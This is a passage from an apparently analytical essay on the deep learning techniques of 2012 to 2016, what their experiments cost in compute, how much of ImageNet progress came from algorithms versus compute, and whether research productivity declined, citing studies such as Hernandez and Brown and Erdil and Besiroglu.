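| ImageNet 2010, first guess | 48.6% | 42.4% |

The ImageNet gain of 6.2 points came from both dropout and the bigger network that dropout made usable. According to an appendix, the network without dropout also lacked two large layers, because those layers overfitted badly. The CIFAR-10 network with dropout also had an extra layer.

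Training the ImageNet network took about four days on one GTX 580, the graphics card that AlexNet used. If the card ran at a third of its top speed, the training took about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, roughly a third of the compute for one AlexNet training run. The whole project must have used more, because Hinton and colleagues compared many network designs before choosing one.

### Adam and batch normalisation

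Adam adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, keep a running average *m* of each weight's gradient *g*, and another, *v*, of its square. With their suggested settings, each step updates the weight *w* as follows:

$$m \leftarrow 0.9\,m + 0.1\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow 0.999\,v + 0.001\,g^2$$

$$w \leftarrow w - 0.001\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + 10^{-8}}$$

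The hats mark the averages after a correction for starting at zero. On the first step, a weight with a gradient of 10 and one with a gradient of 0.00001 both move by about 0.001, so Adam can compensate for fairly small gradients. It would not compensate enough at the bottom of the 20-layer chain, where the constant 10⁻⁸ would be far larger than the gradient and would reduce the step to about a ten-millionth.

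Adam's central loop has seven lines. Kingma and Ba tested it on small problems, including handwritten digits, film reviews and CIFAR-10. It learned faster than the other methods on plain networks with two hidden layers, but on a convolutional network they called its advantage over gradient descent with momentum "marginal". Adam's main benefit there was that researchers didn't have to choose a step size for each layer by hand.

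Batch normalisation keeps the totals inside a network at a steady size throughout training. For each unit, it takes the totals *x* for all the examples in a small batch, subtracts their mean *μ* and divides by their standard deviation *σ*:

$$\hat x = \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}, \qquad y = a\hat x + b$$

The small constant *ε* prevents division by zero. The network learns *a* and *b*, so it can undo the normalisation where that works better. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) argue in *Batch Normalization* that training is otherwise less efficient because each layer must keep adapting to changes in the layers below.

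Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy added batch normalisation to a network similar to GoogLeNet, the 2014 ImageNet winner. The original network needed 31.0 million training steps to reach 72.2 per cent accuracy. Batch normalisation alone cut this to 13.3 million, and further changes, including a learning rate five times as high and no dropout, cut it to 2.1 million. Without normalisation, the higher learning rate made the weights grow too large for the computer to represent. Normalisation also let the network learn with the old squashing formula, reaching 69.8 per cent accuracy instead of doing no better than chance.

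Ioffe and Szegedy used Google's distributed computing system. At 32 pictures per step, the slow run processed almost a billion, about nine times as many as AlexNet's training did. Few universities could have afforded many experiments of that size, though Ioffe and Szegedy also showed a benefit on MNIST with a tiny network.

### Residual connections and attention

By 2015 researchers could train networks with tens of layers, but adding more layers sometimes made them worse. In theory, a deeper network should never have a higher training error than a shallower one, because its extra layers could copy their input. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) showed that training didn't find this solution. With residual connections, a layer only has to learn what to add to its input, so it can copy the input by adding zero.

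| ImageNet error, first guess | 18 layers | 34 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 27.94% | 28.54% |
| With residual connections | 27.88% | 25.03% |

The residual connections added no weights and almost no computation. They made little difference in an 18-layer network but reduced the error rate by 3.5 points in a 34-layer one. In object detection, replacing a VGG network with a 101-layer residual network raised the score on COCO, a harder test than PASCAL VOC, from 21.2 to 27.2.

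Kaiming He and colleagues doubted that vanishing gradients had caused the problem, because their plain networks already used batch normalisation and they had checked that the gradients stayed at a healthy size. Training the plain network for three times as long didn't help. The 20-layer calculation therefore shows one benefit of residual connections, but probably not the main reason they improved these networks.

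Attention deals with a different problem. The first neural translation systems compressed a whole sentence into one list of numbers, however long the sentence was. With attention, the network gives each source word *j* a score $s_j$ for its relevance to the next word of the translation. It then computes a weighted average of the lists $h_j$ that represent the source words:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}, \qquad c = \sum_j a_j h_j$$

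For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three words give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network learns how to score words by backpropagation, along with its other parameters. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio's attention network, trained on one GPU, slightly beat a phrase-based translation system on sentences without rare words.

### What the experiments cost

The table compares the compute used for some of the main experiments with that of one AlexNet training run. The estimates for dropout and attention are based on chip time, and those for residual networks on a count of operations. The transformer figure is from Barnett (2025), *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*.

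| Experiment | Authors | Operations | Multiple of AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, ImageNet network | 5 | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 0.4 |
| Attention, translation network | 3 | 1 × 10¹⁸ | 3 |
| Residual network, 56 layers, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 0.01 |
| Residual network, 34 layers, ImageNet | 4 | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 7 |
| Transformer, all published experiments | 8 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 80 |

A team could therefore have found residual connections on CIFAR-10 with about a hundredth of AlexNet's compute. Even the transformer experiments ran on one machine with eight GPUs.

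The techniques also took little labour to find. The seven papers have 21 authors in total, counting Bengio three times and Glorot twice. If every author spent a full year on each paper, they spent 21 person-years, or about 1 per cent of a year's work by the 1,676 people who attended NeurIPS in 2012.

Published experiments understate the compute that researchers used, because papers rarely describe failed attempts. But Barnett points out that researchers could often have used less. For later language-model techniques, the compute used in the original experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year. The experiments for one 2024 technique, predicting several words at once, used almost 10,000 times as much compute as those for the transformer. Some of this growth may reflect larger budgets rather than a greater need for compute.

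### How much was new?

All seven techniques drew on earlier work. For rectified units, Wikipedia's *Rectifier (neural networks)* cites a 2000 paper on a silicon circuit modelled on the brain's cortex, and Nair and Hinton used the units in neural networks in 2010. Layer-by-layer pretraining, from 2006, had served the same purpose as the one-line rule for initial weights but took much more computation.

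Dropout resembles bagging, a method from 1996 that averages models trained on different random samples. Adam combines AdaGrad, from 2011, with RMSProp, which Hinton presented in an online course in 2012. Researchers had known since at least 1998 that networks learn faster from normalised inputs, and batch normalisation extended this to every layer. Residual networks use shortcut connections, which appeared in textbooks in the 1990s. The LSTM, from 1997, also carries information forward by addition, but it controls the flow with learned gates. Highway networks used similar gates between layers, and residual networks, published a few months later, removed them.

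Of the seven techniques, attention was probably the least familiar in neural networks, but translation researchers had long used software to match the words in a sentence with those in its translation. Attention learns a softer version of this matching.

Some older ideas needed only a small correction. Deng and colleagues report that convolutional networks showed early promise in speech recognition before researchers abandoned them, probably because the networks slid their weights across time. Hidden Markov models already handled variations in timing well. Sliding the weights across frequencies worked much better because it helped with differences between speakers' vocal tracts.

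An idea with precursors looks easier to find in hindsight than it was. Somebody still had to choose the right one of many old methods and find the version that worked. In MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017), David Duvenaud, a computer scientist in Toronto, compared deep learning to engineering before physics. In his example, one person's bridge falls down until somebody adds pillars, and then everybody wants pillars. Finding techniques this way takes many trials, even if each technique that works is simple.

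### Did compute create the supply of ideas?

Compute made the ideas more valuable, but researchers could have tested some of them, such as dropout, much earlier. Hinton and colleagues' smallest MNIST network had about 1.3 million weights. Training it took 3,000 passes through 60,000 images, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations. A GTX 580 at a third of its top speed could do this in 45 minutes. At the speed ratios that Cireşan and colleagues reported, one processor core would have taken 7 to 44 hours in 2010 and one to five weeks in 1998.

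A patient researcher in 1998 could therefore have discovered dropout, but would have gained little from it. Dropout cut a plain network's errors from 160 to about 110, while convolutional networks were down to 40 by 2003. On ImageNet, dropout kept two large layers from overfitting, and the resulting network set a record. This fits Evenson and Kislev's model, in which researchers run trials only when the expected return justifies the cost. Compute lowered the cost of each trial, and it raised the return by letting researchers build networks large enough to need the new techniques.

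*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that faster chips also let researchers test more ideas, but some new techniques came from earlier ideas rather than from compute. Scaled initial weights and batch normalisation made it possible to train networks with dozens of layers. Researchers saw only after these advances that extra layers could raise the training error, a problem that residual connections solved. Kaiming He and colleagues saw the same problem on CIFAR-10, where training a 56-layer network would have taken a few hours on a graphics card from 2010. The chips needed to find residual connections were therefore available about five years before He and colleagues published them.

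### The proposals that failed

A list of famous techniques leaves out most of what researchers tried. Kingma and Ba's paper on Adam gives a small sample from the period. It also discusses AdaGrad, RMSProp, AdaDelta, vSGD, a natural Newton method and the Sum-of-Functions Optimizer, and proposes AdaMax. Of these eight methods, only Adam has a direct descendant among the 36 techniques in Barnett's list, which covers two leading open language models of 2024. Adam builds on AdaGrad and RMSProp, so at least three of the eight made a lasting contribution.

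Other methods gave good results but were not used for long. Hinton and colleagues' ImageNet network used local response normalisation, which reduces a unit's output when its neighbours are very active. Ioffe and Szegedy found it unnecessary once they had batch normalisation. *Normalization Propagation* (2016) proposed an alternative to batch normalisation that didn't depend on the other examples in a batch. That dependence was a real weakness, but other solutions to it became standard.

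Later tests give some idea of how often a published technique works for other researchers. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tried more than 40 changes to the transformer and found that most brought no meaningful improvement. Many of the changes that helped were small, made the model larger or slower, or came from the codebase the team was using.

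*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 newer changes to a language model with 1.2 billion weights (the paper's count of 20 includes the unmodified model). Two changes clearly helped and five clearly did harm, after allowing for chance. A larger model with one of the two helpful changes then failed to train. Each test took about 300 times as much compute as AlexNet's training, but only 16 hours on one machine with eight chips.

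If only one or two in 19 proposals work, the techniques in the seven successful papers took about 200 to 400 person-years to find, counting failures, rather than 21. That would have been at least half a year's work for everyone using deep networks before 2012, but it was a small part of the field's later effort, since more than 5,000 people attended NeurIPS in 2016 alone. The success rate from 2012 to 2016 was probably higher, because early networks had more room for improvement than a well-refined transformer, but these tests covered only published proposals and so left out failures that nobody published. Even counting failures, the techniques probably took little effort to find, though much more than the work behind the famous papers alone.

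### Which techniques lasted?

Companies rarely publish the full designs of their strongest models, so the best evidence comes from open ones. Barnett's list covers Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, both from 2024. Zhao and colleagues' 2026 tests started from a design similar to the older Llama 2.

| Technique | Status in recent language models |
|---|---|
| Rectified linear units | Smoother, gated units such as SwiGLU have largely replaced them |
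| Careful initial weights | Still in use, with different rules |
| Dropout | Rare in the main training run |
| Adam | Still common, in a version called AdamW |
| Batch normalisation | Simpler methods such as RMSNorm have replaced it |
| Residual connections | Still in use, almost unchanged |
| Attention | Still central, with versions that need less memory |

Some replacements are similar to the originals. SwiGLU passes one set of totals through a smooth curve, then multiplies it by a second set. RMSNorm divides a layer's values by their typical size within a single example, so it doesn't depend on the rest of the batch. Narang and colleagues found that SwiGLU did better than rectified linear units, and that RMSNorm did better than layer normalisation, an earlier method that also works within a single example. AdamW differs from Adam only in how it keeps weights from growing too large. Some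 developers, though, have begun to use newer methods such as Muon.

Residual connections and attention have been hard to improve. Zhao and colleagues tried four alternatives to the standard residual connection, and none helped. The worst, which the developers of the Kimi models proposed in 2026, lowered the average test score from 48 to 42 per cent, although Zhao and colleagues tested only one version and didn't tune it. Replacing the formula that makes the attention weights add up to one lowered the score to 32 per cent.

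Dropout was one of the most useful techniques in 2012, but it has lasted least well. Narang and colleagues did not use it in the main training run, and switched off only 10 per cent of units when adapting the model to particular tasks. AlexNet was trained on each photograph 90 times, whereas large language models are trained on most of their text only once or a few times, so they have much less chance to memorise its quirks.

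## How much of the gain in image classification came from algorithms?

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) attributes about 65 per cent of the gain in accuracy between AlexNet in 2012 and ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, in 2015 to better algorithms, and the other 35 per cent to more compute. After 2015 the share due to algorithms fell to about a third. The early share is high mainly because ResNet-50 used only about five times as much compute as AlexNet, so the later fall does not necessarily mean that new ideas slowed.

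### A 1989 network with later techniques

One way to measure algorithmic progress is to add new techniques to an old network. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, did this in *Deep Neural Nets* (2022). He rebuilt the convolutional network that LeCun and colleagues had trained to read handwritten digits in 1989. It had only 9,760 weights and learned from 7,291 images of 16 × 16 pixels. The original images are probably lost, so Karpathy used shrunken MNIST digits instead. The 1989 network had misread 102 of 2,007 test digits, and the rebuilt one misread 82. Karpathy then added newer techniques one at a time, keeping each as he added the next.

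| Network | Passes through the training pictures | Errors out of 2,007 |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 network | 23 | 82 |
| Softmax output and the error measure that goes with it | 23 | 87 |
| AdamW | 23 | 72 |
| Training pictures shifted by up to one pixel | 60 | 43 |
| Dropout and rectified linear units | 80 | 32 |

The new output layer let the network fit its training pictures perfectly, but the network did slightly worse on the test. The shifted pictures helped most, because the network was overfitting. Differences of five or ten errors could be chance, and Karpathy checked each change on the same test digits, which may make the final result look slightly better than it is.

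Together the changes cut the errors by 61 per cent. The last version was trained on 80 passes through the pictures instead of 23, so it needed about 3.5 times as much compute, although Erdil and Besiroglu describe the gain as one made without additional compute or data. Karpathy found that extra passes alone did little for the original network. The extra compute helped only after other techniques had reduced overfitting.

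Karpathy also tried a larger training set of 50,000 pictures, with which the 1989 methods made 54 errors and the later methods made 24. The methods' share of the improvement from 82 errors to 24 depends on which change is counted first, as it did with the logic solvers. The later methods removed 50 errors if they came first, but only 30 if they came after the extra pictures. The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, averages a factor's contribution over every order. By this measure, the methods account for (50 + 30) / 2 = 40 of the errors removed and the extra data for (28 + 8) / 2 = 18, or 69 and 31 per cent of the total. Some of the data's share belongs to compute, because 100 passes through 50,000 pictures took about 30 times as much compute as the original training.

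Some later ideas don't help a network this small. Karpathy expected residual connections and batch normalisation to matter only in much larger networks. He also built a tiny vision transformer, which cuts a picture into squares and processes them much as a language model processes words. It did worse than the convolutional network at the same size. He concluded that someone sent back to 1989 knowing all the later ideas would soon have needed a bigger computer.

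### The compute needed to match AlexNet

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) measured how much compute newer networks needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet. Hernandez and Brown trained a modern copy of AlexNet, which reached a top-5 accuracy of 79.1 per cent. They then found how many passes through the training images each later design needed to reach the same accuracy, and multiplied the passes by the compute per image to get the relative compute.

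| Network | Year | Passes needed | Billions of steps per picture | Compute, AlexNet = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1 |
| VGG-11 | 2014 | 12 | 7.98 | 1.4 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 1/4.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 2015 | 8 | 3.86 | 1/2.2 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 1/25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 1/44 |

By 2019, matching AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less compute than in 2012, so the compute needed had halved about every 16 months. Moore's law would have made chips about 11 times as efficient over the same period. VGG-11 and ResNet-50 look inefficient in the table because their designers wanted record accuracy and made them larger than matching AlexNet required. When Hernandez and Brown shrank ResNet-50 to a more suitable size, its compute fell by another factor of 2.1.

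The 44-fold figure depends on details of the training. AlexNet was within 0.3 points of its final accuracy after 62 passes through the data, and stopping there would have reduced the gain to 30-fold. The usual schedule cuts the step size tenfold after 30 passes, and many newer networks reached AlexNet's accuracy just as that happened. Hernandez and Brown instead lowered the step size gradually, which often made the newer networks look two to four times as efficient. The 44-fold figure also leaves out the compute used in the automated search that produced EfficientNet's design.

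"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" also makes the comparison at ResNet-50's accuracy, which EfficientNet reached four years later with a tenth of the compute. The paper reports that the compute needed halved every 17 months, although a tenfold fall in four years works out at a halving about every 14 months. The savings came faster in translation, where the transformer matched Sutskever and colleagues' 2014 network three years later with 61 times less compute.

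These results show that later networks would have kept much of their lead over AlexNet if limited to its compute, so compute alone can't explain the progress after 2012. They don't show how much compute older vision methods would have needed to match AlexNet, if those methods could have matched it at all. Hernandez and Brown did not try to estimate this, but they suspect that first-time advances like AlexNet save more compute than later improvements do. As an illustration, they guess that scaling up a 2013 game-playing program to AlphaGo's level could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used.

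### Dividing the credit between algorithms, compute and data

Erdil and Besiroglu fitted an equation to published ImageNet results, building on a collection of 124 vision models. The equation predicts *P*, the share of photographs that a network gets right with its first guess:

$$P = \sigma(C)\,\sigma(D), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

$$C = 0.889 + 0.159\,t + 0.154\,\ln(\text{compute})$$

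$$D = 1.783 + 0.019\,t + 0.063\,\ln(\text{data})$$

Here *t* is the number of years since 2012, and compute and data are multiples of what AlexNet used. The terms in *t* stand for algorithmic progress, which makes each operation and each picture count for more. The function σ keeps both factors between 0 and 1. Because the equation multiplies them, a network with too few pictures can't make up for it with compute. (The full version adds a random error to the log-odds of *P*.)

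ResNet-50 came out three years after AlexNet and did about five times as much work per picture. If both networks processed the same number of pictures, the equation gives these accuracies:

| | Algorithms of 2012 | Algorithms of 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's compute | 60.7% | 68.8% |
| Five times as much | 64.8% | 72.0% |

The total gain is 11.3 points. Better algorithms add 8.1 points if they come first and 7.2 if the compute is already there, an average of 7.6. Compute adds 4.1 or 3.2 points, an average of 3.7. Algorithms therefore get 67 per cent of the credit and compute gets 33. Erdil and Besiroglu's own estimates of the inputs give nearly the same result:

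| Comparison | Gain in accuracy (points) | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 13.8 | 65% | 35% | Unchanged |
| ResNet-50 to BiT-L | 10.4 | 31% | 47% | 22% |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-e | 13.8 | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 27.6 | 42% | 44% | 15% |

BiT-L, a very large residual network, and ViT-e, a very large vision transformer, were both trained on far more images than the ImageNet challenge supplied. The paper reports a gain of 23.7 points from AlexNet to ResNet-50, but its other comparisons imply 13.8. Measuring the gains in log-odds hardly changes the shares.

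Most of the algorithmic gain had the same kind of effect as adding compute. Algorithms account for 65 per cent of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50, with 60 percentage points coming from better use of compute and 5 from better use of images.

In the equation, a year of algorithmic progress adds 0.159 to *C*, while doubling the compute adds 0.154 × ln 2, or 0.107. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms, so algorithms doubled it about every eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the equation to many random resamples of their data and report an average doubling time of nine months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4 to 25 months. Over seven years, doubling every nine months means a gain of about 670-fold, while the two ends of the interval mean gains of about 13 million-fold and 10-fold. The speed was therefore considerable,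 but the estimate of it is very uncertain.

### What the equation leaves out

The equation only covers models from AlexNet onward, so it can't measure how much of the 2012 breakthrough came from algorithms. It also uses one rate of algorithmic progress for all years. Erdil and Besiroglu chose this because they had too few early results to estimate each year separately, and they warn against concluding that the pace was constant. More data may not be enough to show whether the pace changed. *Algorithmic progress in language models* applied a similar method to 231 language models and allowed the rate to change at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress looked faster after each of these dates, but the difference was large only for 2017, and the test was too weak to rule out smaller changes.

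The halving time also depends on the target accuracy. By the fitted equation, the compute needed for 60 per cent accuracy halved every 7.7 months, for 80 per cent every 6.7 months, and for 88 per cent every 0.7 months. The ceiling that *D* sets on accuracy probably explains this. With AlexNet's pictures and the algorithms of 2012, σ(*D*) is 0.86, so no amount of compute could have raised accuracy above 86 per cent. When the target is close to the ceiling, raising the ceiling slightly saves an enormous amount of compute.

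Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that Hernandez and Brown found slower progress partly because AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target. But their equation gives less than eight months at about that accuracy, so the easy target can't explain much of the difference from 16 months. The modern copy of AlexNet may explain some of it, because its initial weights were better than the original's, making later progress look smaller. The two results don't really conflict, since 16 months is well inside Erdil and Besiroglu's interval of 4 to 25 months.

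A more serious problem is that laboratories choose how much compute to use. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) describes a laboratory that uses little compute because its algorithms are good enough to win without much. Its results make small training runs look better than they should. An equation fitted to such results then underestimates the effect of compute and attributes too much of the gain to the passage of time. If laboratories with better algorithms use more compute instead, the error is reversed.

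The estimate can be far off. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45 per cent a year was estimated at 93 per cent when better algorithms tended to be used with smaller datasets (a correlation of −0.5), and at 16.5 per cent when they tended to be used with larger ones (+0.5). In controlled experiments on language models, error fell with the amount of data about nine times as steeply as the observational study had estimated. Whitfill's first guess is that the study overstated algorithmic progress about ninefold, though the two kinds of study differ in other ways too. The same objection applies to Erdil and Besiroglu, who also used published results. It doesn't apply to Karpathy, who ran the networks himself, or to most of Hernandez and Brown's comparisons, for which they did the same.

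Finally, the equation includes the number of pictures but not their quality, so better-chosen pictures would appear as algorithmic progress. This can't have affected the comparison of AlexNet with ResNet-50, which used the same pictures, but it may matter for later systems. Data quality seems to matter a great deal in language. Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) compared model designs and training text from 2019 to 2025 in small experiments. On what it calls a naive reading, better text explains most of the progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that data quality may account for most progress in AI software, and that changing the usual assumptions could alter some estimates almost tenfold.

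### Algorithms that help only at large scale

In Erdil and Besiroglu's equation, a year of algorithmic progress is worth the same percentage of extra compute for networks of every size. But some algorithms help more as compute grows. If training runs grow every year, the benefit of such an algorithm keeps growing long after its invention, and the equation may count that growth as the result of new ideas.

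This appears to have happened in language models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency by 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for it by removing techniques from a small transformer and measuring how much compute each one saved. Together, the techniques they tested reduced compute 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold they got by multiplying the individual savings.

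Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023 and could account for a 3,360-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of it came from two changes whose benefits depend on the amount of compute: the switch from LSTMs to transformers, and a better rule for dividing compute between a larger network and more text. At 10¹⁶ operations, about a fiftieth of AlexNet's compute, the total gain could be as small as 20-fold.

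The estimate extrapolates far beyond these experiments, in which the largest transformer had only 29 million weights. If the difference between how LSTMs and transformers improve with compute were a quarter smaller or larger, the total would be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Gundlach and colleagues gave 6,930-fold in another version of the paper. In all these cases, the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain. Scale-dependent changes may matter even more than the paper estimates, because it assumes that mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each word, reduce compute by a constant factor of two. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found reductions of 7-fold and 20-fold, which grew with compute.

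Poor tuning can also make an algorithm's benefit seem to depend on scale. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) tested alternatives to the AdamW optimizer, including Muon. The best ones made training up to 1.4 times as efficient in small networks but only 1.1 times as efficient in a network with 1.2 billion weights. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reported, however, that the gains hold up in larger networks if researchers adjust the settings correctly as the network grows. LSTMs might likewise do better at large scale if researchers tuned them as carefully as they tune transformers.

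In image recognition, the switch to transformers probably mattered much less. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) introduced the vision transformer and found that it needed two to four times less compute than residual networks for the same performance. Adding a convolutional network at the bottom helped slightly at small compute budgets but made no difference in larger models. According to *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025), residual networks do better when trained on smaller image datasets, but vision transformers overtake them as the datasets grow.

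Even the two- to fourfold saving may come from comparing vision transformers with outdated convolutional networks. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) trained newer convolutional networks on billions of labelled pictures. The networks matched the reported results of vision transformers with similar compute, and the best reached 90.4 per cent accuracy on ImageNet. The two designs are also close when trained on ImageNet alone. *ViT-5* (2026) reports 86.0 per cent for its new vision transformer, compared with earlier bests of 85.4 per cent for vision transformers and 85.5 per cent for convolutional networks.

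Residual connections are a clearer case of scale dependence in image recognition, since they helped He and colleagues' 34-layer network much more than their 18-layer one. Part of the 65 per cent credited to algorithms for 2012 to 2015 therefore came from an idea that needed large networks to be useful. That part depended on both compute and the new idea, because the extra layers made results worse without residual connections.

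The split between algorithms and compute probably depends less on scale for images than for language, at least up to 2015. ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet both reached AlexNet's accuracy with less than half its compute, so much of their advantage was already available at AlexNet's scale.

### Does the high early share point to a reset?

The share of the gain due to algorithms fell from 65 to 34 per cent because later networks used far more compute and data. The fall seems to fit a reset, but it can't be evidence that algorithms improved more slowly, because Erdil and Besiroglu assume in their equation that algorithms improved at a constant rate.

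In the worked example, the share of the gain credited to algorithms depends strongly on compute. If ResNet-50 had kept up with the 4.3-fold yearly growth in typical training compute, it would have used about 80 times as much compute as AlexNet instead of five times. Algorithms' calculated share would then have been only 44 per cent, even with the same ideas from 2012 to 2015.

The algorithms' share of the early gain is still evidence against the view that compute caused nearly all the progress. Networks improved a great deal between 2012 and 2015 with only a modest increase in compute, and GoogLeNet's result supports this without relying on the equation. But none of the three methods measures research input, so they can't show whether algorithms improved because of a reset or because more researchers were hired.

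If the benefit of some algorithms depends on scale, growth in compute may also have given researchers a new supply of easy ideas. Forethought describes separate pools of ideas, each worth exploring only once training runs pass a certain size. Deep networks may have been one such pool around 2012. Further increases in compute could then make other pools worth exploring, so researchers could keep finding easy ideas as long as training runs kept growing.

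## How quickly did research productivity fall after 2012?

Research productivity in machine learning fell by 4 to 26 per cent a year, according to *Are Models Getting Harder to Find?*, Tamay Besiroglu's 2020 Cambridge dissertation. In image classification, the decline had begun by about 2016. In speech recognition, the error rate was still falling as fast as ever in 2017, so research productivity fell there only if the number of researchers grew quickly.

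### An estimate from 93 benchmarks

Using results from 93 benchmarks and measuring research input from publications, Besiroglu estimated that research productivity fell by between 4 and 26 per cent a year. Productivity would halve in about 17 years at the lower rate and in 2.3 years at the higher one.

The dissertation deals with two opposing effects. One is crowding, in which researchers duplicate each other's work, making λ less than 1. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises progress by only 41 per cent, so progress per researcher falls by 29 per cent. The other is that researchers can build on methods that others have already found. Research productivity falls when this benefit doesn't offset both crowding and the shrinking supply of easy ideas.

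Besiroglu also corrected for scores near the maximum, which would otherwise exaggerate the fall in research productivity. Counting publications could still make the decline look steeper than it was if each researcher wrote more papers than before.

### How gains shrink on a single benchmark

Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, collected 1,552 record improvements on 435 benchmarks up to November 2021. They measured each gain in log-odds and found that the *n*th improvement on a benchmark was typically proportional to

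$$n^{-0.57}$$

The second improvement is therefore about a third smaller than the first, and the tenth is about a quarter the size of the first. The time between records stayed roughly constant or grew slowly, so progress per year also fell as a benchmark aged. The data were not enough to tell whether gains shrink by exactly this formula or by a similar one.

This pattern doesn't fit the simplest version of Evenson and Kislev's model, in which each research attempt is a random draw from a fixed distribution. If the best result so far is in the top 10 per cent of possible results, beating it takes about ten more attempts. The new record is typically in the top 5 per cent, and beating that takes about twenty. If researchers made the same number of attempts each year, the gaps between records should grow by a factor of about 2.7 each time. The gaps grew far more slowly, so either researchers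 made many more attempts each year or new ideas kept improving the attempts.

Individual gains vary greatly in size. Erdil and Sevilla estimate that about one improvement in 50 is ten times as large as recent ones. AlexNet's gain in log-odds was nearly five times that of the previous year's winner. By their estimates, about one time in ten, the second improvement on a benchmark is at least that many times as large as the first, so AlexNet's jump alone was not extraordinary. It was more unusual that gains stayed large for the next three years.

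The formula describes what happens as a benchmark gets older, whether researchers introduced it in 2005 or 2018, so it can't show when a decline happened across the whole field. It also doesn't include how many people were working on the benchmark.

### Retests of reported gains

Some reported gains disappeared when other researchers repeated the comparisons under equal conditions. This happened in metric learning, which trains a network to give similar pictures similar lists of numbers, for uses such as image search. Researchers often claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a training formula from 2006.

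In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) tested 14 methods from 2006 to 2019 with the same network. They tuned each method in 50 rounds of automatic search, without using the test pictures, and then averaged ten training runs. The table shows how often the picture that the network ranked as most similar to a given one belonged to the same category.

| Method | Birds | Cars | Products |
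|---|---|---|---|
| Network before metric learning | 51.1% | 46.9% | 50.7% |
| Contrastive loss, 2006 | 68.1% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Best method from 2016 to 2019 | 67.7% | 85.5% | 76.2% |

The newer methods cut errors by about a fifth on cars and a ninth on products, but not at all on birds. Musgrave and colleagues found several reasons why papers had reported much larger gains. Some had compared a new method on a better network with old methods on a worse one. Many had copied poor results for the old methods from a 2016 paper instead of running them properly. Most had used the test pictures to choose their settings, which makes a method look better than it is.

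In image classification, a retest found real progress, but some of it came from better training rather than the new designs that papers had credited. *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) kept the 2015 design of ResNet-50 and changed only the training method.

| Training method | Passes through the pictures | Accuracy, first guess |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 2015 | 90 | 75.3% |
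| Best earlier method | 400 | 79.5% |
| New short version, smaller pictures | 100 | 78.1% |
| New long version | 600 | 80.4% |

The long version cut errors by 21 per cent but needed almost seven times as much compute as the original. The short version needed only a little over half as much, because it trained on smaller pictures, and still gained 2.8 points. Better training methods therefore produced a real improvement. But a new design with an accuracy of 79 per cent would have looked 3.7 points better than the original ResNet-50, although it was 1.4 points worse than a well-trained one. (Chance matters little here. Over 100 training runs from different random starts, the standard deviation was about 0.1 points.)

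Optimisers, such as Adam, are rules for turning gradients into changes in a model's weights. In *Descending through a Crowded Valley*, Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2020) listed more than a hundred optimisers and tested the 15 most popular on eight problems. They used four amounts of tuning and four ways of changing the step size during training, for a total of 53,760 runs. No optimiser was best in every test, and the newer ones did not consistently beat Adam, which dates from 2014. Trying several optimisers with their default settings worked about as well as tuning the settings of one. Schmidt and colleagues concluded that "there are now enough optimizers" and that researchers should look for larger improvements.

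Their problems were small, and the longest took about five and a half hours on one GPU. Two later studies tested optimisers on language models. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* compared 11 optimisers and traced many of the claimed gains to comparisons with poorly tuned older methods. It also found that the ranking often changed during training, so a short test could identify the wrong optimiser as best. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), some methods beat a well-tuned AdamW for certain lengths of training, while others consistently did worse. Zhao and colleagues had a similar result when they tested 19 changes to the transformer in 2026 and found two clear successes.

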